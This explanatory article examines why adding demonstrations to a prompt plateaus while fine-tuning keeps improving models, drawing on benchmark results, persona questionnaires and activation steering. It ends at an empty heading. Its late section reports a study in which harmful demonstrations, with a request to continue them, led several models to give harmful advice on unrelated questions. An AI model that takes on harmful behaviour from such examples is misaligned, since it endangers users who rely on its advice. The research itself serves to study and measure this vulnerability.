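# Why in-context steering plateaus with more demonstrations when fine-tuning does not

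## Steering by demonstrations, fine-tuning, and what counts as a plateau

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. People can change its behaviour with demonstrations, each a request paired with the kind of response they want. They can put the demonstrations in the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the demonstrations and changing its weights, the numbers that make it up. A few demonstrations can have a large effect with either method. As more are added, the effect of prompting tends to level off, while fine-tuning keeps improving the model.

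*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only to predict text. The researchers put between 3 and 200 demonstrations of good answers in its prompt and scored its replies to new requests. Three demonstrations helped, 30 helped somewhat more, and 200 did no better than 30. When they fine-tuned the same model on demonstrations from the same collection, its scores kept rising as the number of demonstrations grew into the thousands, but it took about 2,000 to match what the prompt had achieved with 20 or 30. An explanation of the plateau has to account for why later demonstrations improve the model as training data but add almost nothing in a prompt.

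### What a prompt does and what training does

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. A base model is trained to predict the next token on a very large body of text, and an instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions. Both have a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens they can take in at once. Mistral-7B-v0.2, the other base model that Zhao and colleagues used, has a window of 32,000 tokens, enough for about 50 of their demonstrations. Llama's window of 128,000 tokens fits more than 200.

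Nearly all current models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the design as a shared channel to which every component adds. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model adds something to that vector and passes it on. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at any point are the model's residual activations. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

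new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens. Each of several parallel "heads" uses three fixed matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The head multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token it can draw on to get a score. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the values in those proportions and writes the result into the current token's vector. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It maps the vector into a larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function, and maps it back to its original size. The model seems to store facts largely in these MLP layers.

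A demonstration in the prompt can affect the reply only through attention, which carries information from the demonstration's tokens to the reply's tokens. The matrices that carry this information stay the same whether the prompt holds three demonstrations or 200.

Fine-tuning changes the matrices. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training lowers, the loss, as the average of −log p over the tokens of the training examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A correct token with a probability of 0.2 contributes 1.61 to the loss, and one with 0.5 contributes 0.69. A gradient step computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and moves all of them a little way downhill:

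new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Training repeats such steps, usually over several passes through the data. Afterwards the demonstrations can go, because their effect is in the weights.

### What counts as in-context steering

In-context learning is any change in a model's output caused by examples in the prompt while the weights stay fixed. Its best-known use is few-shot task learning, where the prompt shows a few solved problems and the model solves another. The demonstrations are meant to raise accuracy, which is measured against an answer key. In-context steering uses demonstrations to change how a model behaves, including its style, persona, and stance, and whether it answers a request or just continues its text.

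Instructions in a system prompt (the text a developer puts before a conversation) describe the desired behavior instead of demonstrating it. Prompts often combine instructions with demonstrations. URIAL, an existing prompt for base models, contains written rules and three demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues scored Mistral with every subset of the demonstrations, with and without the rules. Adding demonstrations improved the quality of first replies, but the rules made no clear difference. This result covers one base model, and a model trained to follow instructions might well benefit more from the rules.

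Activation steering changes a model's activations rather than its prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, subtracting one average from the other to get a direction d, and adding a multiple of d to the activations while the model runs. Like prompting with demonstrations, this leaves the weights unchanged, but the experimenter can set the steering strength directly, which isn't possible with demonstrations.

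A model that merely copies the format of the answers it has been shown is hard to classify as either steering or task learning. Zhao and colleagues tested something close to this by deleting the requests from the prompt and leaving only the answers. They scored replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades on a scale up to 10. Mistral scored 6.52 with no demonstrations, 6.94 with three answers alone, and 6.99 with three full demonstrations, so nearly all of the gain came from seeing what an answer looks like. Copying a format is therefore steering, and it may be most of the steering that three demonstrations provide. With six, the requests started to matter, as answers alone scored 7.02 and full demonstrations 7.43. When the researchers paired each of three requests with the next one's answer, the score fell to 5.04, well below the score with no demonstrations.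 Copying a format can also look like task learning. If a scoring program accepts only a bare letter, a model that starts replying that way will appear to have become more accurate.

Label flipping is harder to classify, but it belongs with task learning. Bigelow and colleagues showed a model sentences from financial news in which the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings, and measured how far it adopted the new scheme. As in steering, the demonstrations have to overcome a strong habit. But the new scheme is arbitrary and gives each sentence one right label, so the score is in effect accuracy. The experiment is useful mainly as a contrast, since the model needed many more demonstrations to flip its labels than to take on a persona.

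### Three ways for a curve to stop rising

A plot of a behaviour's strength against the number of demonstrations can flatten simply because the model already shows the behaviour almost every time. This is ceiling saturation, and Bigelow and colleagues designed their main experiments to produce it. They gave models demonstrations that answered in character as a persona, such as a narcissist, then asked whether the models would say statements typical of that persona. They chose personas for which they expected a match of nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations. The flat tops of those curves therefore don't show whether there is a limit to how strongly a prompt can steer a model.

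The interesting case is a plateau below the ceiling, where extra demonstrations change the score by less than the measurement noise even though the behaviour could still become stronger or better. Showing that the behaviour could still improve requires separate evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence is that Meta's instruct version of the same model scored 8.27 on first replies, while the base model with the URIAL prompt scored 6.95. This gap shows that the model can score higher than it does with the prompt, but it leaves open whether any prompt could reach that score, because the instruct version had far more training than a prompt could match.

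Adding demonstrations can also lower scores. Each MT-Bench conversation has a follow-up request, and replies to it got worse with more demonstrations, eventually becoming worse than those of the base model with no demonstrations. The likely cause is that every demonstration contained a single request and a single answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three demonstrations to two turns each, Llama's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though Mistral's barely moved, from 5.55 to 5.68. Averaging over both turns would combine a rise in first-turn scores with a fall in follow-up scores, and the result would look like a plateau.

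### How axes and measures make plateaus

A learning curve can look flat while the error is still falling. Many learning curves roughly follow a power law, in which the error shrinks as A/n^α, where n is the number of examples and A and α are constants. Bigelow and colleagues assume a power law plus a floor for how well a model predicts each further demonstration in its prompt. The invented numbers below compare an error of 0.6/√n with the same error plus a floor of 0.10 that no amount of data removes.

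| Demonstrations | Error without a floor | Error with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 16 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| 64 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| 256 | 0.038 | 0.138 |
| 1,024 | 0.019 | 0.119 |

On linear axes, both curves drop steeply and then look almost flat. They have the same shape because they fall by the same amounts. On log-log axes, the curve without a floor is a straight line with a slope of −1/2, because every fourfold increase in data halves the error, while the curve with a floor bends towards the horizontal. If each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error, the error has not plateaued.

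*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on simple word tasks with up to 32 examples in the prompt. On a task about capitals, accuracy plateaued a little short of 100%, at 96.7% with 4 examples and 96.9% with 32. On antonyms, it rose from 90.4% with 8 examples to 93.8% with 16 and 95.5% with 32. The error rate therefore fell by more than half between 8 and 32 examples, from 9.6% to 4.5%, even though the accuracy curve appears to level off. The first doubling removed 35% of the errors and the second removed 27% of those left, which suggests that the error rate has a floor somewhere below 4.5%, though these points are too few to settle it.

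The same arithmetic applies to steering. A prompted model might be 2 points short of the best possible judge score at 30 demonstrations, with the shortfall shrinking as a power law with exponent α. If α were 0.5, 250 demonstrations would cut the shortfall to 0.7 points, and the improvement would be easy to see. If α were 0.1, the shortfall would still be 1.6 points, and noise could easily hide the gain of 0.4. A flat stretch between 30 and 250 demonstrations therefore rules out fast improvement but not very slow improvement.

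The choice of measure can change the shape of a curve as much as the choice of axis. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, and argued that a measure that gives no partial credit can turn smooth improvement into a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a hidden score that grows smoothly as a·log(s) + b, where s is the size of the model. If we record only whether the score exceeds a threshold, the result goes from 0 to 1 in a single step.

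Put demonstrations in the place of size and the step leaves a false plateau on either side. Say that a prompt gradually raises the probability of an in-character answer to one yes-or-no question:

| Probability of the in-character answer | Is it the model's likeliest answer? | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | no | −2.2 |
| 0.30 | no | −0.8 |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | yes | 4.6 |
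| 0.999 | yes | 6.9 |

A researcher who records only the most likely answer sees no change, then a jump, then no further change. The token probability shows the change in the middle rows but looks flat by the last two. The log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), show that the prompt still has an effect in those last rows, and independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Across many questions whose answers switch at different points, the yes-or-no rate changes gradually. Bigelow and colleagues averaged token probabilities over 100 random prompts per setting, so their smooth curves describe the average prompt and may not fit any individual one.

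A smoother measure can still mislead, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, replying to Schaeffer and colleagues. On a logarithmic axis, a jump in accuracy from under 10% to almost 100% can look like steady progress. Partial credit may also reward the wrong thing. For example, a model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Judge scores carry a similar risk, because GPT-4 as a judge combines tone, layout and correctness into one number. If demonstrations fix the tone and layout early on but do nothing for correctness, the total flattens below 10 even though the style has reached its ceiling.

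### What a fair comparison can hold fixed

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) noted that most earlier comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning had set a very large prompted model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, against a fine-tuned model with 350 million. With the same models and the same number of examples for both methods, the supposed advantage of prompting on unfamiliar test data often vanished. A fair comparison needs at least the same model, demonstrations, test and settings for generating text. The settings matter because Zhao and colleagues found that a prompted base model did badly when they sampled its words at random from the full range of probabilities, while the instruct model's performance held steady. Random sampling alone would therefore have widened the gap between them.

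Ghosh and colleagues argue against comparing the raw loss of a prompted model with that of a fine-tuned one, because the two differ in both their input and their weights, and either can shift the probabilities for reasons unrelated to learning. Using an artificial language with a strict grammar, they instead compared probabilities within each model, testing whether it gives grammatical strings a higher probability than nearly identical ungrammatical ones. Steering studies that grade finished replies avoid most of this problem, because the same judge grades both sets of replies.

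Prompting and fine-tuning can't be compared on fully equal terms. A model processes a prompt once for each reply, whereas Mosbach and colleagues trained for 40 passes over the data and Ghosh and colleagues for up to 50. Ghosh and colleagues tried to even this out by repeating the examples in the prompt, but the results got worse. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of compute once, while a long prompt takes extra compute every time it is used. Finally, the context window limits how many examples a prompt can hold. Mosbach and colleagues used models that could take 2,048 tokens, and for one of their datasets 32 examples were already too many to fit.

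Zhao and colleagues tested prompts with up to 250 demonstrations but fine-tuned on up to 4,000, so beyond 250 they compared measured fine-tuning results with an assumption that the prompt's performance would have stayed flat. They also changed the training recipe, making 6 passes over the data in batches of at most 8 for up to 300 demonstrations, and 15 passes in batches of 128 for 1,000 or more. On Llama, fine-tuning caught up with the prompt only at 1,000 or more demonstrations, so some of its late gain may come from the extra passes rather than the extra demonstrations.

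## How behaviour changes as demonstrations are added

The fullest record of the plateau comes from Zhao and colleagues, who took their demonstrations from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers. To create it, researchers had a language model list useful skills, such as developing training programmes, and then had GPT-4-Turbo write requests that each combined two random skills, along with long, carefully structured answers. Zhao and colleagues drew random sets of up to 50 demonstrations for Mistral and 250 for Llama, and placed them in the prompt below URIAL's written rules. They repeated each setting with five draws, because a single draw might contain unusually good or bad demonstrations. GPT-4 graded the replies on MT-Bench.

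Mistral's scores for the first reply, like Llama's, rose up to about 20 demonstrations and then levelled off. Past 100 demonstrations, Llama's scores fell slightly. Keeping URIAL's own three demonstrations in the prompt alongside the new ones did not really change the shape of the curve.

MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so the researchers also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on 805 single-turn requests. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for the length of its answers. The figures below show the average and spread over three runs.

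| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, wins (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 ± 0.0 | 3.0 ± 0.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 ± 0.7 | 8.7 ± 2.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 ± 1.3 | 11.6 ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 ± 0.4 | 15.1 ± 1.9 |
| 20 | 13.2 ± 0.7 | 15.2 ± 0.8 |
| 30 | 12.5 ± 0.1 | 13.9 ± 0.2 |
| 40 | 12.5 ± 1.3 | 15.0 ± 0.7 |
| 50 | 13.8 ± 0.7 | 15.5 ± 0.8 |

A single demonstration gave Mistral about three quarters of its largest gain. Llama needed ten demonstrations to reach its plateau, after which its win rate varied between 13.9% and 15.5% without a trend. Both win rates level off far below 100%, although a model of this size might not win many comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo under any prompt.

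### Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same two base models on random sets of 3 to 4,000 SkillMix examples. Even six passes over three examples did not leave a model that was good for little else. On Mistral, fine-tuning and prompting gave almost identical first-reply scores at every size up to 50, the most examples that fit in the prompt. Prompting scores were flat from about 20 or 30 examples, so fine-tuning can't have improved much between there and 50 either. Fine-tuning's lead on Mistral comes entirely from using more examples than the prompt could hold.

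The Llama results are more informative because its context window holds five times as many demonstrations. Prompting did better than fine-tuning with 3 to 30 demonstrations, and fine-tuning didn't reach prompting's best score with any number of demonstrations that fits in the window. The plateau is therefore no reason to prefer fine-tuning for someone who has a few dozen good examples and uses this model.

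The two methods differ most on the second reply in a conversation. Fine-tuned models got better at it as the training set grew, and the fine-tuned Mistral almost matched the official instruct version, even though every training example had only one request and one answer. Prompted models got worse at it with the same examples. The effects of fine-tuning carried over to longer conversations, while the prompted models seem to have copied the single-exchange form of the examples along with their style.

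Giving URIAL's demonstrations a second turn had raised Llama's second-reply score. The researchers also had GPT-4o write a follow-up question and answer for SkillMix examples, and added these two-turn demonstrations to URIAL's three. With three of these added, and a line of text separating the two kinds, the second-reply score was 6.71 on Llama and 6.31 on Mistral, against 5.17 and 5.68 with no prompt. With six added, it fell to 6.33 and 5.78. The lack of a second turn therefore can't cause the plateau, since scores stopped rising just as early with two-turn demonstrations.

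Both methods also depend on the quality of the examples. When Zhao and colleagues replaced SkillMix with Evol-Instruct, an older set of 70,000 requests and answers, prompting and fine-tuning both scored lower at every size. On first replies, three random Evol-Instruct demonstrations did worse than URIAL's three, while three from SkillMix matched URIAL's on Mistral and beat them on Llama. The score at which a curve flattens depends heavily on the data, and is separate from the number of demonstrations at which it flattens.

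### Choosing demonstrations instead of adding them

If later demonstrations add little because most of them are mediocre, carefully chosen ones should work better than a large random sample. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a greedy search, adding one demonstration at a time without reconsidering earlier choices. They tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth demonstration after URIAL's three and kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score. They then searched a shortened list for a fifth and a sixth.

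| Prompt | Llama, MT-Bench first reply | Mistral, MT-Bench first reply | Llama, AlpacaEval wins (%) | Mistral, AlpacaEval wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL's three demonstrations | 6.95 | 7.00 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| plus one chosen | 7.61 | 7.52 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| plus two chosen | 7.77 | 7.47 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| plus three chosen | 7.81 | 7.43 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

On both models, one chosen demonstration matched the best first-reply score reached with any number of random ones. Llama's final score of 7.81 closes about two thirds of the gap between URIAL and the instruct version. Scores still plateaued, and did so sooner than with random demonstrations. Most of the 100 candidates improved the score when added as a fourth demonstration, but few did as a fifth or sixth, and on Mistral the second and third chosen demonstrations gave no improvement.

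Part of the gain on MT-Bench is probably an artefact of the search, because picking the best of 100 prompts by their score on 80 conversations favours prompts that happen to suit those conversations. Using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge for the search and GPT-4 for the final scores does not remove this bias. The improvement on AlpacaEval is smaller and less regular. On that benchmark, URIAL with the selected additions did worse than ten random SkillMix demonstrations without URIAL's three, which won about 15% of comparisons in the earlier table.

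Demonstrations that work well for one model may also work poorly for another. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate search of Evol-Instruct for demonstrations that suited Mistral, then gave the resulting prompts to two other base models. Mixtral-8x22B, a much larger model, scored 8.28 with URIAL alone and 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58 with one, two and three added demonstrations. The score of a version of Llama-2-7B rose from 5.19 to 5.57 with two additions and fell to 5.10 with three.

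Flattening could also mean that the model pays no attention to demonstrations after the first few. The tests with mismatched answers count against this, at least up to six demonstrations. The first-reply scores for Llama are:

| Content of the prompt | Three demonstrations | Six demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Answers without requests | 6.83 | 6.98 |
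| Requests with answers to others of the same type | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Requests without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Each request with the next one's answer | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Requests with answers of a different type | 3.73 | 4.36 |

Llama scored 6.25 without any demonstrations, and six demonstrations with shifted answers lowered its score almost to the minimum of 1. The difference between matched and shifted answers was 1.3 points with three demonstrations but 5.7 with six, so the fourth, fifth and sixth demonstrations clearly had a strong effect on the replies. The pattern is less regular on Mistral, which scored slightly higher with six shifted demonstrations (5.59) than with three (5.04), although answers from the wrong category lowered its score from 4.13 to 1.50. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with 30 or 100 demonstrations, where the plateau is well established and inattention would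 be a more plausible explanation.

Results from the older Llama-2 base models support the view that demonstrations improve replies more than the other parts of such prompts do. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) split the URIAL prompt into its layout, rules and three demonstrations, and tested every combination on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. GPT-4o graded the replies out of 5. Every prompt with demonstrations beat every prompt without them. Even the smallest model's lowest score with demonstrations (4.19) was higher than the largest model's best score without them (3.81).

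On the 7-billion-parameter model without the special layout, however, adding the rules to the demonstrations raised the safety grade from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. MT-Bench has no category for safety, which may be why the rules had appeared to make no difference there. Huang and colleagues also replaced URIAL's three answers with answers from GPT-4, and found that the two smaller models did better with the originals while the largest usually did better with GPT-4's. They tested only three demonstrations or none, so their results don't show how performance changes with each added demonstration. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, a 2025 study, extends the same kind of comparison to small models and languages other than English.

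### Where the prompted model still falls short

A plateau below the ceiling raises the question of what the missing points consist of. Zhao and colleagues break MT-Bench down by category for Llama with URIAL's three demonstrations and for the instruct version, averaged over both replies:

| Category | Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.25 |
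| Extracting information | 5.95 | 8.78 | 2.83 |
| Coding | 4.35 | 6.40 | 2.05 |
| Roleplay | 6.95 | 9.00 | 2.05 |
| Reasoning | 3.95 | 5.70 | 1.75 |
| Writing | 7.60 | 9.20 | 1.60 |
| Humanities | 9.00 | 9.80 | 0.80 |
| Science and technology | 8.00 | 8.60 | 0.60 |

The prompted model comes close in the humanities and in science, where a well-organised explanation earns most of the marks. It is furthest behind in mathematics and in extracting information, where an answer can be well organised and still wrong. This fits the researchers' conjecture that a model can infer the style of the answers from a prompt, but the prompt gives too weak a signal for it to benefit from many examples. Roleplay and writing fit the conjecture less well, because they are matters of style and the gaps there are still large. Some of those gaps will come from the second replies, which the single-exchange demonstrations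 made worse. The breakdown covers only prompts with three demonstrations, so it can't show which categories improve between three and thirty.

The gap also varies between models. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 7.61 on first replies, beating its instruct version, which scored 7.37. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on first replies, one point below the released GPT-4 of March 2023, and 5.04 on second replies, where the released model scored 9.03. If the instruct version's score is taken as the ceiling, some prompted base models have plenty of room to improve and others have none. A flat curve for instruction following therefore may not mean that the model has plateaued below the ceiling.

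Zhao and colleagues tested where in a reply the prompt has its effect. They fed Mistral 25 SkillMix answers token by token and compared the base model's next-token probabilities with those it gave after prompting or fine-tuning. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. With URIAL in the prompt, the probabilities differed markedly from the base model's over the first few tokens and then became nearly the same. After fine-tuning on only three examples, they stayed different throughout the answer, and fine-tuning on 4,000 increased the difference. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that demonstrations are crucial for the early part of a response and redundant for the later part.

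In the test, the base model continued reference answers, so it always had good text to follow. A model that makes a mistake halfway through its own reply doesn't have that help. Within that limit, the results suggest that a prompt starts a reply in the right manner and the base model can carry on from there. If so, extra demonstrations have little left to change once the opening is right. Distance from the base model also doesn't measure quality. Fine-tuning on three examples moved Mistral's probabilities much further than URIAL did, but first-reply scores stayed about the same.

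### Personas that reach the ceiling

Questionnaires about personas produce a very different curve. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of one of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions that ask whether the model would say a given statement. The in-character answer is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half, so a model can't do well just by agreeing. Each demonstration is one of these questions with its in-character answer, and the score is the probability the model assigns to the in-character answer to a new question.

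These personas start with low probabilities because instruct training suppresses them. The score rises slowly with the first demonstrations, then climbs steeply through 50% and flattens close to 100%. Narcissism needed more demonstrations than the other four. The same S-shape appeared in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while the larger Llama-3.1-70B began to answer in character after only a few demonstrations. For traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, the curve starts higher and can flatten earlier. Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's predictions improve as a power law in the number of demonstrations, and Bigelow and colleagues built this into the Bayesian model they fitted to the curves.

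The persona and MT-Bench curves both rise and then flatten within a few dozen demonstrations, but the persona curves flatten because scores are near their ceiling. An experiment by Bigelow and colleagues gives direct evidence that the later demonstrations still have an effect. When they used activation steering to push the model away from a persona, it needed more demonstrations to reach the same score, but it still came close to the ceiling with a long enough prompt. Demonstrations that had made no visible difference without steering now raised the score.

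On MT-Bench, the score stops rising below a level the same model can reach, as its instruct version and the greedy search both show. Nobody has run the matching experiment of pushing the model away from following instructions and testing whether the fiftieth demonstration helps bring it back. If it did help, the plateau would look more like a limit on what demonstrations can improve than a failure to use them.

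The two tasks also differ in how closely the demonstrations match the test question. A persona demonstration has the same form as the test question, and its one-word answer bears directly on the model's next word. An MT-Bench reply can run to hundreds of words on a subject that none of the demonstrations mention. A SkillMix answer about planning a computer course for older people may help a model lay out its reply, but it contains nothing that would help with an algebra problem. Bigelow and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on the questionnaires, so their curves don't show how many training examples it would take to match the prompt. On this measure, fine-tuning could hardly do better than a prompt that already reaches almost 100%.

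Statements describing a persona can flatten a curve even faster than demonstrations. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, listed between one and several such statements in the system prompt as principles to abide by, for example that it is important to do a thorough job. They then asked six small instruct models yes-or-no questions about 32 traits. Their steerability index for k statements compares the model's answers with those of an imaginary model that always answers in character:

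index = (distance to the target before steering − distance after k statements) / distance between the two extremes

The index is 0 if the statements don't change the model's behaviour and negative if they shift it in the wrong direction. Adding statements usually shifted behaviour further. The more advanced models reached higher values and flattened sooner, which Miehling and colleagues attribute to their better grasp of the intended behaviour from the first statements, making the rest redundant. Some curves, especially for Phi-3-medium, fell again as statements were added.

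Much of this flattening looks like ceiling saturation, because the index divides by the full scale and doesn't adjust for how much room the model has left. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered in line with agreeableness 98% of the time before any steering, so its index for greater agreeableness could never rise much above 0.02. Its unsteered score averages about 0.75 over all 32 traits, so it can rise by roughly 0.25 or fall by roughly 0.75. In the summary of four groups of traits, a single statement raised the score by 0.22 or lowered it by 0.56. The two averages don't cover exactly the same traits, but they suggest that one statement moves the score through most of the available range.

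Yes-or-no questions may also hide changes that open-ended replies would reveal. In one example from the same study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct denied that it often starts arguments, whether its prompt contained one, two or three statements favouring agreeableness. But GPT-4o judged the reply with three statements the most agreeable, because that reply expressed a stronger commitment to harmony. One example proves little, but it shows how a behaviour can reach the maximum score on a questionnaire when it could still become stronger in ordinary conversation.

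The model's usual behaviour also affects how many demonstrations a style requires. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a small test in which Phi-3-mini wrote feedback in one of several "cognitive styles". One example was enough to get mostly "evaluate" feedback, which is the model's usual style. With one example of "create" feedback, the model still tended to write in the "analyze" or "evaluate" style, but it moved towards "create" as more examples were added. The same model's curves for two styles can therefore flatten at different points just because one style is closer to its usual behaviour.

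### How instruction training changes the response

The main MT-Bench curves come from base models and the persona curves from instruct models, so instruction tuning could explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and found that demonstrations did not raise its scores. Without demonstrations it scored 7.92 on first replies and 7.18 on second replies, and URIAL lowered these to 7.58 and 6.48. Larger sets of SkillMix demonstrations also lowered its scores slightly. This is probably because the model already answered requests better than a base model does with any of the prompts, and the demonstrations shifted its replies towards a less suitable style.

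*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) separates two uses of examples that few-shot experiments often treat as one. In capability elicitation, the examples prompt the model to use knowledge or skills it already has, usually to find a single correct answer. In-context steerability is the ability to shift towards a new pattern that only the examples reveal, such as one person's opinions or writing style. A steerable model has to consider many possible patterns and use the examples to choose between them.

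They compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on more than 90 tasks, many of which involve predicting a particular person's answers from their earlier ones. Instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On free-text tasks, the instruct versions gave the right continuation a lower probability in 117 of 144 comparisons. On ordinary tests of ability, by contrast, instruction training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

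The researchers suggest that instruction training might leave a model with strong priors that examples can't easily override. This seems hard to reconcile with the persona results, in which Bigelow and colleagues took an instruct model from low probabilities to nearly 100%. The difference may be in how consistent the examples are. Persona demonstrations all support the same behaviour, so they eventually override even a strong prior. A real person's survey answers are much less regular, and a model with a strong prior about the usual answer may not adjust to them. With up to 21 earlier answers in the prompt, the base version of Gemma correctly predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey 42.1% of the time, and the instruct version 40.4%. Both figures are so far below 100% that a plateau on this task would have little to do with reaching maximum accuracy.

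Training can also make a model better at using examples. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on long sequences of examples from many different tasks, in which making good use of earlier examples made later ones easier to predict. On multiple-choice tasks held out of training, the fine-tuned models gave the right answers a higher probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 comparisons, but their accuracy was higher in only 3, lower in 2 and about the same in 10. How much a model gains from demonstrations therefore depends partly on its training, and two models of the same design may plateau differently. The researchers averaged each result over prompts with different numbers of examples, all within 1,024 tokens, so the results don't show where any of the curves flattens.

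### When a model treats examples as behaviour to continue

Counting demonstrations assumes that the model treats each one as a demonstration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, using eight harmful answers that gave reckless advice about money or extreme sports. One prompt presented each answer as a reply to a user's question, and the other presented the same text as excerpts from documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 new questions, many on unrelated subjects, and had a second model judge whether the replies were broadly harmful.

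The experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ten separate sets of answers for each subject. When the prompt presented the financial advice as demonstrations, 30.6% of the new replies were harmful, compared with 0.6% when it presented the advice as documents. The figures for extreme sports were 32.3% and 0.8%. These gaps of 30.0 and 31.6 points appeared in all ten sets, and they barely shrank when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Human raters who didn't know which prompt had produced each reply found gaps of similar size.

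Further tests separated the effect of the examples' layout from the effect of instructions about how to use them. Questions and answers labelled as bad examples produced no harmful replies. When harmful answers were presented as the assistant's earlier replies, 3.9% of new replies were harmful, rising to 52.3% when the prompt also included a request to continue in the same way. The same request after harmless answers produced no harmful replies. Layout made little difference by itself, and a high rate of harmful replies required both harmful examples and a request to continue them.

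This matters for the plateau because the same number of examples can lead to very different levels of behaviour. It might also help explain why base models improved almost as much from three bare answers as from three full demonstrations. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may continue any series of answers. An instruct model can respond to the same text in other ways. When Zhao and colleagues put only the requests in the prompt, the instruct version of Mistral sometimes answered all of them, and its first-reply score fell to 4.29.

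Models differ widely in how far they follow such examples. Liu and colleagues found smaller gaps in Grok 4.1: 10.9 points for financial advice and 12.5 for examples expressing false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 6.2 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no harmful replies with either kind of prompt, but the researchers checked only 32 replies per condition for these three models.

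No one appears to have published a curve for a current frontier model that follows an ordinary style or persona from a few demonstrations to several hundred, let alone one that compares prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. The nearest thing is a smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues on Gemini, in which they varied the number of demonstrations and recorded the percentage of harmful replies among those coherent enough to score:

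| Demonstrations | Financial advice (%) | False beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 39.7 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 27.4 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 48 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 12.7 |

The effect of the false beliefs levels off after about four demonstrations, well below 100%. The effect of the financial advice is already at its strongest with two demonstrations and fades after eight, as the model refuses more often. Safety training makes Gemini more likely to refuse this behaviour than a harmless style, so ordinary steering may not show the same decline. The researchers also used only one set of examples for each column, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effects of the particular examples or the length of the prompt.

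## Why task accuracy often keeps rising for longer

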